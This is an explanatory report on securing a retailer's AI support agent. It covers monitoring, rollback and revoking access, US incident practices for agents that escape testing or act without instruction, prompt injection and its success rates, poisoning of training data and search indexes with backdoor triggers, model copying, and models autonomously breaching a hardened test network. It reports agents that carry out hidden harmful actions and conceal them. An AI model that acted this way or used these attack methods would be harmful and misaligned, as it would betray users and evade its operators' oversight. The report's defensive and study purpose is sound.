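The retailer can ease the conflict by storing the two kinds of record separately. Tool-call records need only a customer number, an order number and the action, so the retailer could keep them for a year. It could delete the text of conversations after 90 days and let only a few people read it before then. But an engineer who discovers an attack five months after it happened could see what the agent did but not the message that made it do so. The retailer could reduce this problem by keeping the full text of any conversation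 in which a filter blocked something or an employee overruled the agent.

### Who reads the logs

Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, told Congress in October 2026 that the companies that build the most capable models rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to sift through (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The US agencies caution against depending on AI alone for this monitoring. Experts who spoke to Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, favoured a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI.

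The retailer can do much of its monitoring with simple counts. A short program can compare the number of closed cases or address look-ups in the past hour with the usual figure and alert someone if it jumps. The alert doesn't depend on what a message says, so an attacker cannot avoid it through clever wording. It will miss a slow attack that stays under the limit, so a person also has to read a sample of conversations each week. The Australian guidance suggests giving priority to cases where a guardrail triggered or a human reviewer refused an action.

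### Backups and known good versions

The retailer needs to be able to restore several parts of an AI system, which change at different times, whereas a backup of an ordinary program is a copy of its files.

The retailer can't copy its main model, so the nearest equivalent to a backup is a pinned release, plus another release that has passed the same tests in case the provider withdraws the first. For a small model it has downloaded, the retailer should keep the file, its hash and the version of the software that loads it.

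An index usually stores each passage of text with a list of numbers that a separate model calculates to represent the passage's meaning. An engineer can rebuild the index from the original documents, so those are the most important things to back up. Restoring a saved copy of the index is quicker and more predictable than rebuilding it, because a rebuilt index may give different search results if the model has changed. After someone corrects a document, the agent keeps receiving the old passage until the index updates.

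Memory is the hardest part to restore. It consists of whatever the agent's software saves from one conversation for use in a later one, and useful notes are mixed with bad ones. Restoring last night's copy would discard today's useful notes along with the bad ones. If every note is saved with a time and a conversation number, an engineer can remove only the notes from the affected conversations. Old copies may also contain details that a customer has since asked the retailer to delete, so the retailer would have to repeat those deletions after restoring.

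No credential that the agent holds should open any of these backups.

The Australian guidance recommends keeping versions of an agent so that an organisation can roll it back to known good behaviour. The most recent version before the alarm may already contain the fault, which could have gone unnoticed for a week. If the logs include release numbers, an engineer can find the release in which the strange behaviour first appeared and go back to the one before it.

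A rollback affects only what the agent does next. Staff can reopen a wrongly closed case in seconds, but they cannot recall an email that contained another customer's address. Under the guidance, organisations should therefore classify an agent's actions by reversibility, as well as by impact and likelihood. The retailer can use that classification to decide which actions need approval beforehand.

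### Withdrawing an agent's access

When an agent misbehaves, the retailer has to cut it off from its tools before it works out why. Asking the model to stop is unreliable for the same reason that a prompt cannot enforce access. A better order of work is:

1. Turn off the affected tool at the server in front of it, so that further calls fail whatever the model produces.
2. Cancel the agent's tokens and suspend its identity.
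3. Look for jobs already in a queue, since another program may still carry them out.
4. Save the agent's memory and logs, then stop the program.

The Australian guidance makes suspending an agent easier with a registry of approved agents. Every service refuses any agent or key that is not in the registry, so an engineer can cut an agent off everywhere by removing one entry. This works only if each service checks the registry at every request.

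It is not always necessary to shut an agent down completely. The same guidance recommends designing agents to keep partly working when some functions fail. For example, the retailer's agent could still explain the returns policy with its database access switched off. If nobody knows the cause of the problem, a complete shutdown is safer, provided there are enough staff to answer the email.

The retailer should rehearse all this and time it. The agent in the inventory has three machine identities. If only one engineer knows how to cancel the database account, the plan fails when that engineer is on holiday.

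### The October 2026 practices for agents that misbehave

NIST, CISA and the NSA wrote their October document after a summer of unusual incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reports. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's preferred term for AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

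- **Prepare:** (1) design and implement technical controls; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) validate and secure the monitoring itself.
- **Respond:** (5) collect, keep and analyse evidence; (6) mitigate and shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** (7) verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify government; (10) share information publicly.

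Much of the preparation is ordinary hygiene, such as least privilege and restricted network access. NIST, NSA and CISA add some measures specific to agents. Organisations should limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents cannot coordinate without permission, and should watch for any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also plan responses to particular scenarios and build the means to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also ask for drills, a severity scale, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors. Johnson adds that executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

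The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. Unlike an ordinary cyber security incident, in which someone's system is the target, a control incident originates from the AI system itself. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent pay out money, the agencies do not count this as a control incident, because they treat the agent as having followed an instruction. They do count unauthorised payments that the agent makes without such prompting. The agencies want organisations to set criteria for near-misses too, meaning events that could easily have become control incidents.

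This distinction is useful to a developer studying why its models misbehave, but less so when an alarm goes off, because nobody yet knows whether an attacker was involved and the same switch has to work either way.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is particularly concerned with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, although NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. The retailer has little use for advice on copying weights, but drills, evidence and a tested off switch are as relevant to it as to a laboratory.

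Parnes (2026) criticises the reporting stage in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The NIST document does include coordination with affected parties and a channel for their reports, which partly answers the criticism. But it is voluntary and addresses the organisations that run the agents, so a company cannot count on being told when a stray agent has entered its systems.

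Many firms are not yet ready to follow the advice. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thinks few have updated their incident plans for AI, even where they have rehearsed for ransomware and data theft, though he offers this as an impression, without survey figures (*Thought for the week*, 2026). Official guidance is also still changing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 400 participants in May, lists future work that includes revising NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do.

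### A day of wrong refunds

The agent in the retailer's inventory could not issue refunds. Suppose that in January the retailer gives it a refund tool with a limit of £50 per order. Under the returns policy, customers get their money once the warehouse has received the goods. The agent normally issues about six refunds an hour.

One Monday, a marketing employee rewrites the policy page to announce a longer return period after Christmas and accidentally drops the sentence about the warehouse. The retailer has not yet put that page under change control, so the new text goes straight into the index. From 09:20, the agent refunds almost anyone who says they want to return something. It now issues 30 refunds an hour, 24 of them wrong.

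The problem first appears in the record of tool calls. A rule that counts refunds sends an alert when they pass 20 in an hour, which happens just before ten. The head of customer support, who owns the agent, turns off the refund tool at 10:05 and asks staff to handle refunds by hand. By then the agent has made 18 wrong refunds averaging £35, a loss of £630. If the retailer had relied on the finance team to notice at 17:20, eight hours after the first mistake, the agent would have made 192 wrong refunds at the same rate, a loss of £6,720.

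The software could also have switched the tool off automatically when the alert fired, which would have saved nine minutes and about four refunds. During working hours that is a small gain, and a false alarm during the sales would annoy customers with real claims. At two in the morning, when nobody is there to read the alert, the automatic switch is clearly better.

The lead engineer saves the logs and the agent's memory before looking for the cause. The conversation history, which the platform provider holds, contains ordinary requests and no hidden instructions. The release number shows that the model and the standing instructions are the same as on Friday, but the version of the returns policy changed at 09:10. To confirm that this change is the cause, the engineer runs several of the morning's messages with each version of the policy. With the old version, the agent asks for the goods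 back before refunding.

This probably isn't a control incident under the US agencies' definition, because the agent followed text its operator supplied. It would be closer to one if the warehouse sentence had still been in the text and the agent had ignored it. The retailer would then also want to send the evidence to the developer and the platform provider, and which of them was accountable for the loss would depend on how they had divided their responsibilities.

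The engineer restores Friday's policy page and index, deletes memory entries from the 18 conversations in case any of them record that a customer needn't return the goods, and leaves the model as it is. Restoring a backup doesn't recover the refunded money, but the payment company may be able to cancel refunds it has not yet paid out, and some customers will send their goods back anyway. Support staff write to the 18 customers to explain. Whether the retailer must also tell a regulator depends on local law.

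Before turning the refund tool back on, the retailer should make the tool's server check the warehouse's records and refuse any refund for goods that have not arrived. That check would have stopped all 18 refunds, whatever was written on the policy page. The engineer also adds the morning's messages to the regression tests, and a staff member approves each refund for the first week.

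## Attacks on models that basic controls can only limit

A careless edit caused the wrong refunds in January, and no attacker was involved. Even if the retailer now has change control on every page, current patches on every server and short-lived keys everywhere, an attacker can still write to the support address, because the agent's job is to answer messages from strangers.

Basic controls therefore can't reliably prevent prompt injection. Nor can they reliably prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with text that a model learns from or looks up, or model copying, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. None of these attacks requires a break-in. Basic controls can still greatly reduce the damage from some of them.

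### How prompt injection works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating which token is likely to come next from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. The program puts the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into one prompt. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, the model uses that line in its calculation just as it uses the recruiter's instruction.

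Developers can train a model to prioritize the recruiter's instruction, or mark the CV as data. These measures make the bad outcome less likely but don't rule it out.

Security researchers call the CV case "indirect" prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. Indirect attacks can be harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model rarely failed against attacks through the chat but failed more often against attacks through tools and outside content. The retailer's agent receives text by both routes.

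### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with government institutes and several AI developers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, that an agent would read during an innocent task. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply hid what it had done. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

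The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates average over novices and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information would do better. An attacker who doesn't care about concealment would also succeed more often, because Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about twice as often as it both carried it out and hid it.

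Those models are now old, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported results for a newer one, Claude Opus 5, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts, and 2.0% of the time when given 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, which the other developers' models may have had. In September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 described it as Anthropic's most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

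A fixed set of attacks is a fairly easy test of a defence, because its developer can prepare for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences tried to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

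Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers who refine their methods. The results for Opus 5, with its extended reasoning switched on, were:

| Type of task | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts: model alone | Successful attempts: with safeguards | Scenarios beaten at least once: model alone | Scenarios beaten at least once: with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
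| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |

The success rate per attempt can mislead. Fewer than six in a thousand attempts in the coding scenarios worked, but a persistent attacker succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios.

Repeated attempts don't help attackers equally on every task, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older benchmark, on which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some tasks are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the retailer can't work out its risk from an average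 and has to test its own agent.

The browsing result is a remarkable improvement, but The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates it. Even if the attempts were independent and the test resembled real attacks, no successes in 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. Much of the protection also came from the safeguards. One program inspects what comes in from tools and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model failed in 29.7% of browsing attempts without these safeguards and in none with them.

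That zero is for an Anthropic product with its strongest safeguards on. The retailer built its own agent, so it would have to ask which of those safeguards come with the rented model and supply the rest. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives another reason for caution. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its tasks are closer than short tests to the work companies want agents to do.

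Least privilege limits what a successful attack can do, and logs can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can be an early sign. If the ticketing server refuses six calls in an hour from one customer's conversation, someone should read that conversation. David C also warns against lists of forbidden phrases and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

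### Poisoned training data

Developers train large models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can write pages that link a rare phrase to some unwanted behaviour and hope that the developer collects them. Training on those pages adjusts the model's weights so that the phrase makes the behaviour more likely, which researchers call a backdoor. Without the phrase the model behaves normally, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

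Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison each model they trained, whatever its size. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the documents taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of its training data. Large models had seemed very hard to poison because it was thought that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data.

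Gibberish is only a nuisance. The experiment doesn't show whether so few documents could teach a model something more harmful, such as leaking data, or whether the result holds for the much larger models that companies rent today. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, but one person could write 250 web pages.

In May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* announced joint guidance from American agencies and foreign partners on protecting data from development through operation. Ordinary data security prevents some poisoning. If a developer limits who can edit a dataset and records a hash of each file, an intruder can't later change the data unnoticed. But checking hashes won't detect a web page that was already malicious when the developer collected it, because the file hasn't changed since. Restoring a backup also helps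 only if the developer knows which copy is clean.

The retailer can do little about this. Its 400 regression tests would miss a backdoor unless one happened to contain the trigger, so the retailer has to rely on the developer's care and on limits to what the agent can reach.

### Poisoned documents in the index

Poisoning the documents that an agent looks up is quicker than poisoning its training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. The retailer's index contains old tickets, and customers wrote much of the text in them. In October, an attacker could open a ticket that contains a false statement about refunds and a hidden instruction. If another customer asks a similar question in December, the software could find the old ticket, and the agent could repeat the statement or follow the instruction. A filter that checks only new messages would miss the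 attack, because the December customer's message is harmless.

Basic controls are much more effective here than against poisoned training data. The retailer already needs to stop the agent from showing one customer's tickets to another. If the software retrieves only the signed-in customer's tickets, the attacker's October ticket can't reach anyone else. That leaves the returns policy, which few people can edit and which is now checked before it enters the index.

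The rule is harder to apply when an agent's job is to read everyone's tickets, for example to find the most common complaints. Such an agent should be able to write a report but not send email or change records.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can send the model many questions, keep the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model against that company's terms.

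In a September 2026 joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by the end of 2024. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

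The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. This is hard to judge from the volume of copying, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and billions of copied ones would matter mostly in the later stages, when a model learns to reason, write code or use tools. The advisory says the companies target those skills, which are expensive to develop independently. Some of its details don't fit together well. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists among the sources GPT-5, which OpenAI released only in August 2025.

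Copying a model can also remove its safety measures. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said in April that copying can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers ideologically neutral. Other safeguards can be lost too, because a company that trains on another model's answers can leave out the refusals, and the original developer's filters don't come with the copy.

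The agencies recommend that AI companies:

- look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance
- subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the copies turn out worse
- share information with cloud platforms and resellers

Monitoring individual accounts can miss someone who spreads a million requests over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, because each account sends only ten a day, far fewer than many honest customers do. One company might also see only a small part of the traffic, so sharing information is the most promising of the three.

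Changing the answers is riskier. Suppose the retailer opens a second account in late November and immediately uses it heavily for the Christmas rush. If the provider mistakes this for an attempt to copy the model, the retailer's agent could start giving slightly worse answers, and nobody at the retailer would know why. A provider that uses this method should at least give business customers a way to prove who they are.

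The usual controls on accounts and keys make copying slower and more expensive. They also stop copiers from using someone else's account. A key leaked from the retailer, for example, would give them access in the retailer's name and at its expense. But a provider can't sell answers and also keep them secret, so some copying will continue.

### Working out the expected loss

A simple calculation helps a firm decide how much to spend on a better-defended model and how much on tighter access:

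*expected loss = chance that an attack succeeds × cost of what the system can reach*

Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, while hygiene mainly reduces the cost of a successful attack by limiting what the attacker can reach. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of at least one successful prompt injection in a year against an ordinary model, and a 2% chance against a more robust model with filters. Suppose also that each exposed customer record costs the retailer £2 in letters, staff time and compensation.

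If the agent's key gives access to all 200,000 records, one successful attack could cost £400,000. If the database returns only the signed-in customer's record, but the retailer has overlooked 400 old tickets containing other people's details, a successful attack could cost £800.

| | Agent can reach every record (£400,000) | Agent can reach 400 old tickets (£800) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (20% chance) | £80,000 a year | £160 a year |
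| Robust model with filters (2% chance) | £8,000 a year | £16 a year |

The narrower access cuts the expected loss by a factor of 500, compared with a factor of ten for the better model. Those factors come from invented numbers, and a firm whose agent already has narrow access would gain more from a better model.

The two defences also hold up differently as attacks increase. If the retailer faced ten times as many attacks, and they were independent, the 2% chance would rise to about 18%. The expected loss with the robust model and full access would then be about £73,000, nearly as much as with the ordinary model at the original number of attacks. Sending more messages would not increase the number of records within reach.

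An average can also hide how large a rare loss would be. A 1-in-50 chance each year of losing £400,000 is an expected loss of only £8,000 a year, but a mid-sized retailer might not survive losing £400,000 in one year.

The calculation is less useful for copying, because the attacker takes the product itself. A developer could limit how much each customer can use, but that would also limit its sales.

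### Is AI security a separate discipline?

People who write security guidance disagree about whether AI needs its own rules and specialists. The Five Eyes agencies and CIS would extend existing frameworks to cover AI. Others think an approach developed for conventional software leaves too much out.

The best evidence for treating AI as ordinary IT comes from actual incidents. Attackers stole cloud credentials through MLflow because it badly checked a web address. CreditNirvana left a key on a web page. Even at Meta, where attackers talked to a chatbot, the missing safeguard was a comparison of two email addresses. Hiring a machine learning expert instead of fixing these problems would not have made a firm any safer.

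This record probably makes prompt injection look rarer than it is. To count as successful in the Gray Swan competition, an attack generally had to leave no sign in the agent's reply, and real attackers can hide their attacks in the same way. Use of a stolen key may show up in a log, but a user whose agent was manipulated into leaving one email out of a summary sees no reason to investigate.

The argument for a separate discipline rests on how models work. David C finds that many people experienced in web security misunderstand prompt injection because they compare it to SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made them rare. Language models have no equivalent default to wait for. Security teams also have to test differently, by estimating how often an attack works instead of confirming that a patch has fixed a flaw.

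The UK government took this side in January 2025, when it published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. It justified a separate code by saying that AI differs from other software, and it listed data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks. These examples are reasonable for training data and prompts, which existing baselines don't fully protect, but less convincing for documents in an index, which ordinary access rules can protect quite well.

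Nasr and colleagues, who specialise in attacking AI, think their own field has forgotten the lessons of older security work. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works and will adapt to it, but many researchers test defences for language models against a fixed list of old attacks. AI security needs to adopt the cryptographers' assumption when testing defences.

How much specialist knowledge an organisation needs depends mostly on what it does. A developer has to filter training data, train models against new attacks and recognise attempts to copy a model that are spread over thousands of accounts, and none of the baselines explains how. The retailer does none of this. Its existing engineers can secure the agent if they learn to assume that any message might take control of the model, and to test the agent many times instead of once.

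## Evidence on how well the basics work and how widely they are applied

Most of the evidence that cyber hygiene works comes from ordinary IT, such as office laptops, email accounts and web servers. Researchers have measured very little about how well the same practices work for models and agents. The evidence from ordinary IT is still relevant to the retailer, whose agent depends on servers, logins and keys, but it doesn't show how much safer the agent becomes once those are secured.

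### The insurance figure for Cyber Essentials

The best-known figure comes from the British government, which reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Claims are a useful measure because insurers pay only for real losses, whereas surveys of "attacks" mix serious break-ins with phishing emails that nobody opened. The comparison is weak, however, because organisations choose whether to adopt the controls, and those that do may already be more careful about security.

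The government also published an impact evaluation of the scheme in 2024, which relied heavily on the opinions of certificate holders. Of these, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is weak evidence, because people who have spent money and effort on a certificate have reason to think it was worthwhile, and a firm that has had no break-in can't easily tell whether that was due to the controls or luck.

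*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a more technical study from Lancaster University, examined which of 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet would have been stopped by the Cyber Essentials controls in the networks of small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. This result doesn't depend on which firms choose to get certified, but the study covers the kind of attack the scheme was designed for and assumes that each firm applies the controls properly.

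### Why careful firms distort the comparison

A firm that applies for a certificate is probably already more careful than average. It may train its staff, replace old computers and employ someone who reads security news. Such a firm would make fewer insurance claims even if the certificate did nothing, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 firms, half are careful and each have a 2% chance of making a claim in a year, and half are careless and each have a 10% chance. The certificate doesn't change either group's chance of a claim, but careful firms are much more likely to apply for it.

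| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims | Claims per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Not certified | 410 | 490 | 57.2 | 6.4 |

The certified firms make 56% fewer claims, thanks to a certificate that does nothing.

The published difference in claims is 92%, which is harder to attribute to selection alone. Firms without the controls would have to be 12.5 times as prone to claims for reasons unrelated to the controls. A gap that large is possible if the two groups differ greatly in size or industry, but it seems unlikely. If selection accounted for a 56% drop, as in the example, the controls would still have to cut the remaining claims by about 82% to reach the published figure. The controls therefore probably prevent many losses, though fewer than the published figure implies.

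St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required its network of roughly 2,800 advice businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the version in which an assessor tests the controls. It reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. Because the requirement covered careless businesses as well as careful ones, this evidence is less affected by selection bias than a comparison of firms that volunteered. But it is still one company's count, with no comparison group of similar businesses that went uncertified over the same period.

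A better test would offer free certification to firms chosen by lottery, then compare their insurance claims with those of firms that entered but were not chosen. This would be cheap by the standards of public research, and the government should run it because it recommends the scheme to every business in the country.

### Matching controls to attack techniques

CIS used a different method in its *Community Defense Model*, whose second version came out in 2021. CIS picked five common types of attack and listed the techniques that appear in each, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. It then checked which of its safeguards defend against those techniques.

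| Type of attack | Techniques covered by IG1 | Techniques covered by all CIS safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 77% | 94% |
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |
| Hacking of web applications | 86% | 98% |
| Misuse of access by insiders | 86% | 90% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% | 95% |

The first group of controls (IG1) provides most of the protection, which supports CIS's advice that a small firm should begin there. The result for web applications is surprising because IG1 omits the entire control on application software security. Much of the coverage comes from general measures such as secure configuration and account management.

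These percentages are the share of attack techniques that IG1 defends against, not the share of attacks it would stop. An attack usually needs several techniques in a row, and the defender has to block only one. If an attack needed four techniques, and each had an independent 77% chance of being blocked, only about 0.3% of attacks would get through. But attackers don't choose techniques at random. An attacker who knows which techniques the victim has left uncovered can try to use only those, and IG1 would then offer little protection.

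The mapping also depends on expert judgement about what a safeguard should do, so a firm that collects logs but never reads them gets the same credit as one whose staff monitor them day and night. The CIS percentages don't cover prompt injection or poisoned training data, because they are based on MITRE's main ATT&CK catalogue, which describes attacks on conventional networks. MITRE lists attacks on AI systems in a separate catalogue, ATLAS.

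### Which controls reduce losses

Some of the basics have much better evidence behind them than others. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed studies that tried to measure how security controls affect real outcomes. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet, consistently came first, followed by speed of patching. Firms that moved their email to the cloud or avoided certain makers' remote-access products made fewer insurance claims.

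Meyer and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts and found that a second login factor cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. In the same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found a far smaller benefit for whole companies. Both findings can be right, because Microsoft's researchers measured the risk to each account and Marsh measured the risk to each company. If a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can look for the other ten. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm carries out a control matters more than whether it has the control.

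In the Marsh study, the strongest measure was hardening, or secure configuration. Firms that did it were between five and six times less likely to have a serious incident. Firms that patched severe flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one as firms that didn't. Clients described their own security on a form that affects their insurance premiums, and the results are open to the same selection bias as the Cyber Essentials figure.

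For the retailer, these findings support taking the experiment tracker off the public internet before buying any new security product. The figures for the second login factor don't apply to the agent's keys, because software has no phone on which to approve a login. The alternatives are to give the keys short lifetimes and narrow permissions, but no comparable study has measured how well these work for agents.

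### What the agencies saw in late 2026

These studies all describe attackers of a few years ago. By autumn 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it carry out much of an attack by itself. Security firms first built such programs to test their clients' defences.

Britain's NCSC had recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. NCSC's post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes attack frameworks that search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run, especially with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. They can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. But they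 exploited no new kinds of weakness, and NCSC judged that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that this might change if their developers started to care about stealth.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, reaches the same view from numerous American incidents that CISA responded to at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the frameworks did not change the attackers' methods or targets but let them try more organisations and more routes into each. In *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, Geller (2026) conveys the message that companies need the same protections as before, but sooner.

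Most of the measures on CISA's list are familiar, including exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, using phishing-resistant login, applying least privilege and separating networks. A few respond to the speed of the attacks. CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and to decide in advance who may isolate which system, so that nobody has to track down a manager during an attack.

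These observations come from people who investigate real break-ins, and two national agencies made them separately. However, an agency hears mainly from victims. It can see that a victim had left a server unpatched, but it usually doesn't know how many well-run organisations resisted the same attack, or how many lost data without noticing. The claim that good practice would have prevented a break-in is a judgement made afterwards, case by case. It is likely to be right when the cause was an exposed key, and less certain when the attacker had several other routes to try.

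The American NSA's claim to have validated its hygiene guide against AI-generated attack plans is stronger but harder to check. NSA makes it in one sentence of the guide's summary, without naming the models or giving the number of attacks it tried or how many failed. Resisting a plan is also easier than resisting an attacker, who can write another plan if the first fails. NSA itself warns later in the guide that its measures don't cover every possible attack and that organisations should not rely on them alone.

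### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and let AI models attack it without human help. The result, which came a week after NCSC's post, was much less reassuring than the post.

AISI's earlier tests were easier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which imitates a small, weakly defended company. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the new network, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December.

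Zero Energy imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains, one each for the company's offices, IT management and research. The network has single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review the design.

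Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no login for the network. It received only a goal, which was to recover the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator account. That hash would give it control of the domain's Windows systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
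| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months on the test network and expected it to last much longer.

The way the models got in is more troubling than the price. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals, rather than simply running known tools until one worked. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. NCSC's November finding that attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses describes criminals with cheap models, and may not apply to the best models.

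### How much the result counts against the basics

The test had several limits, and most of them favoured the attacker:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.
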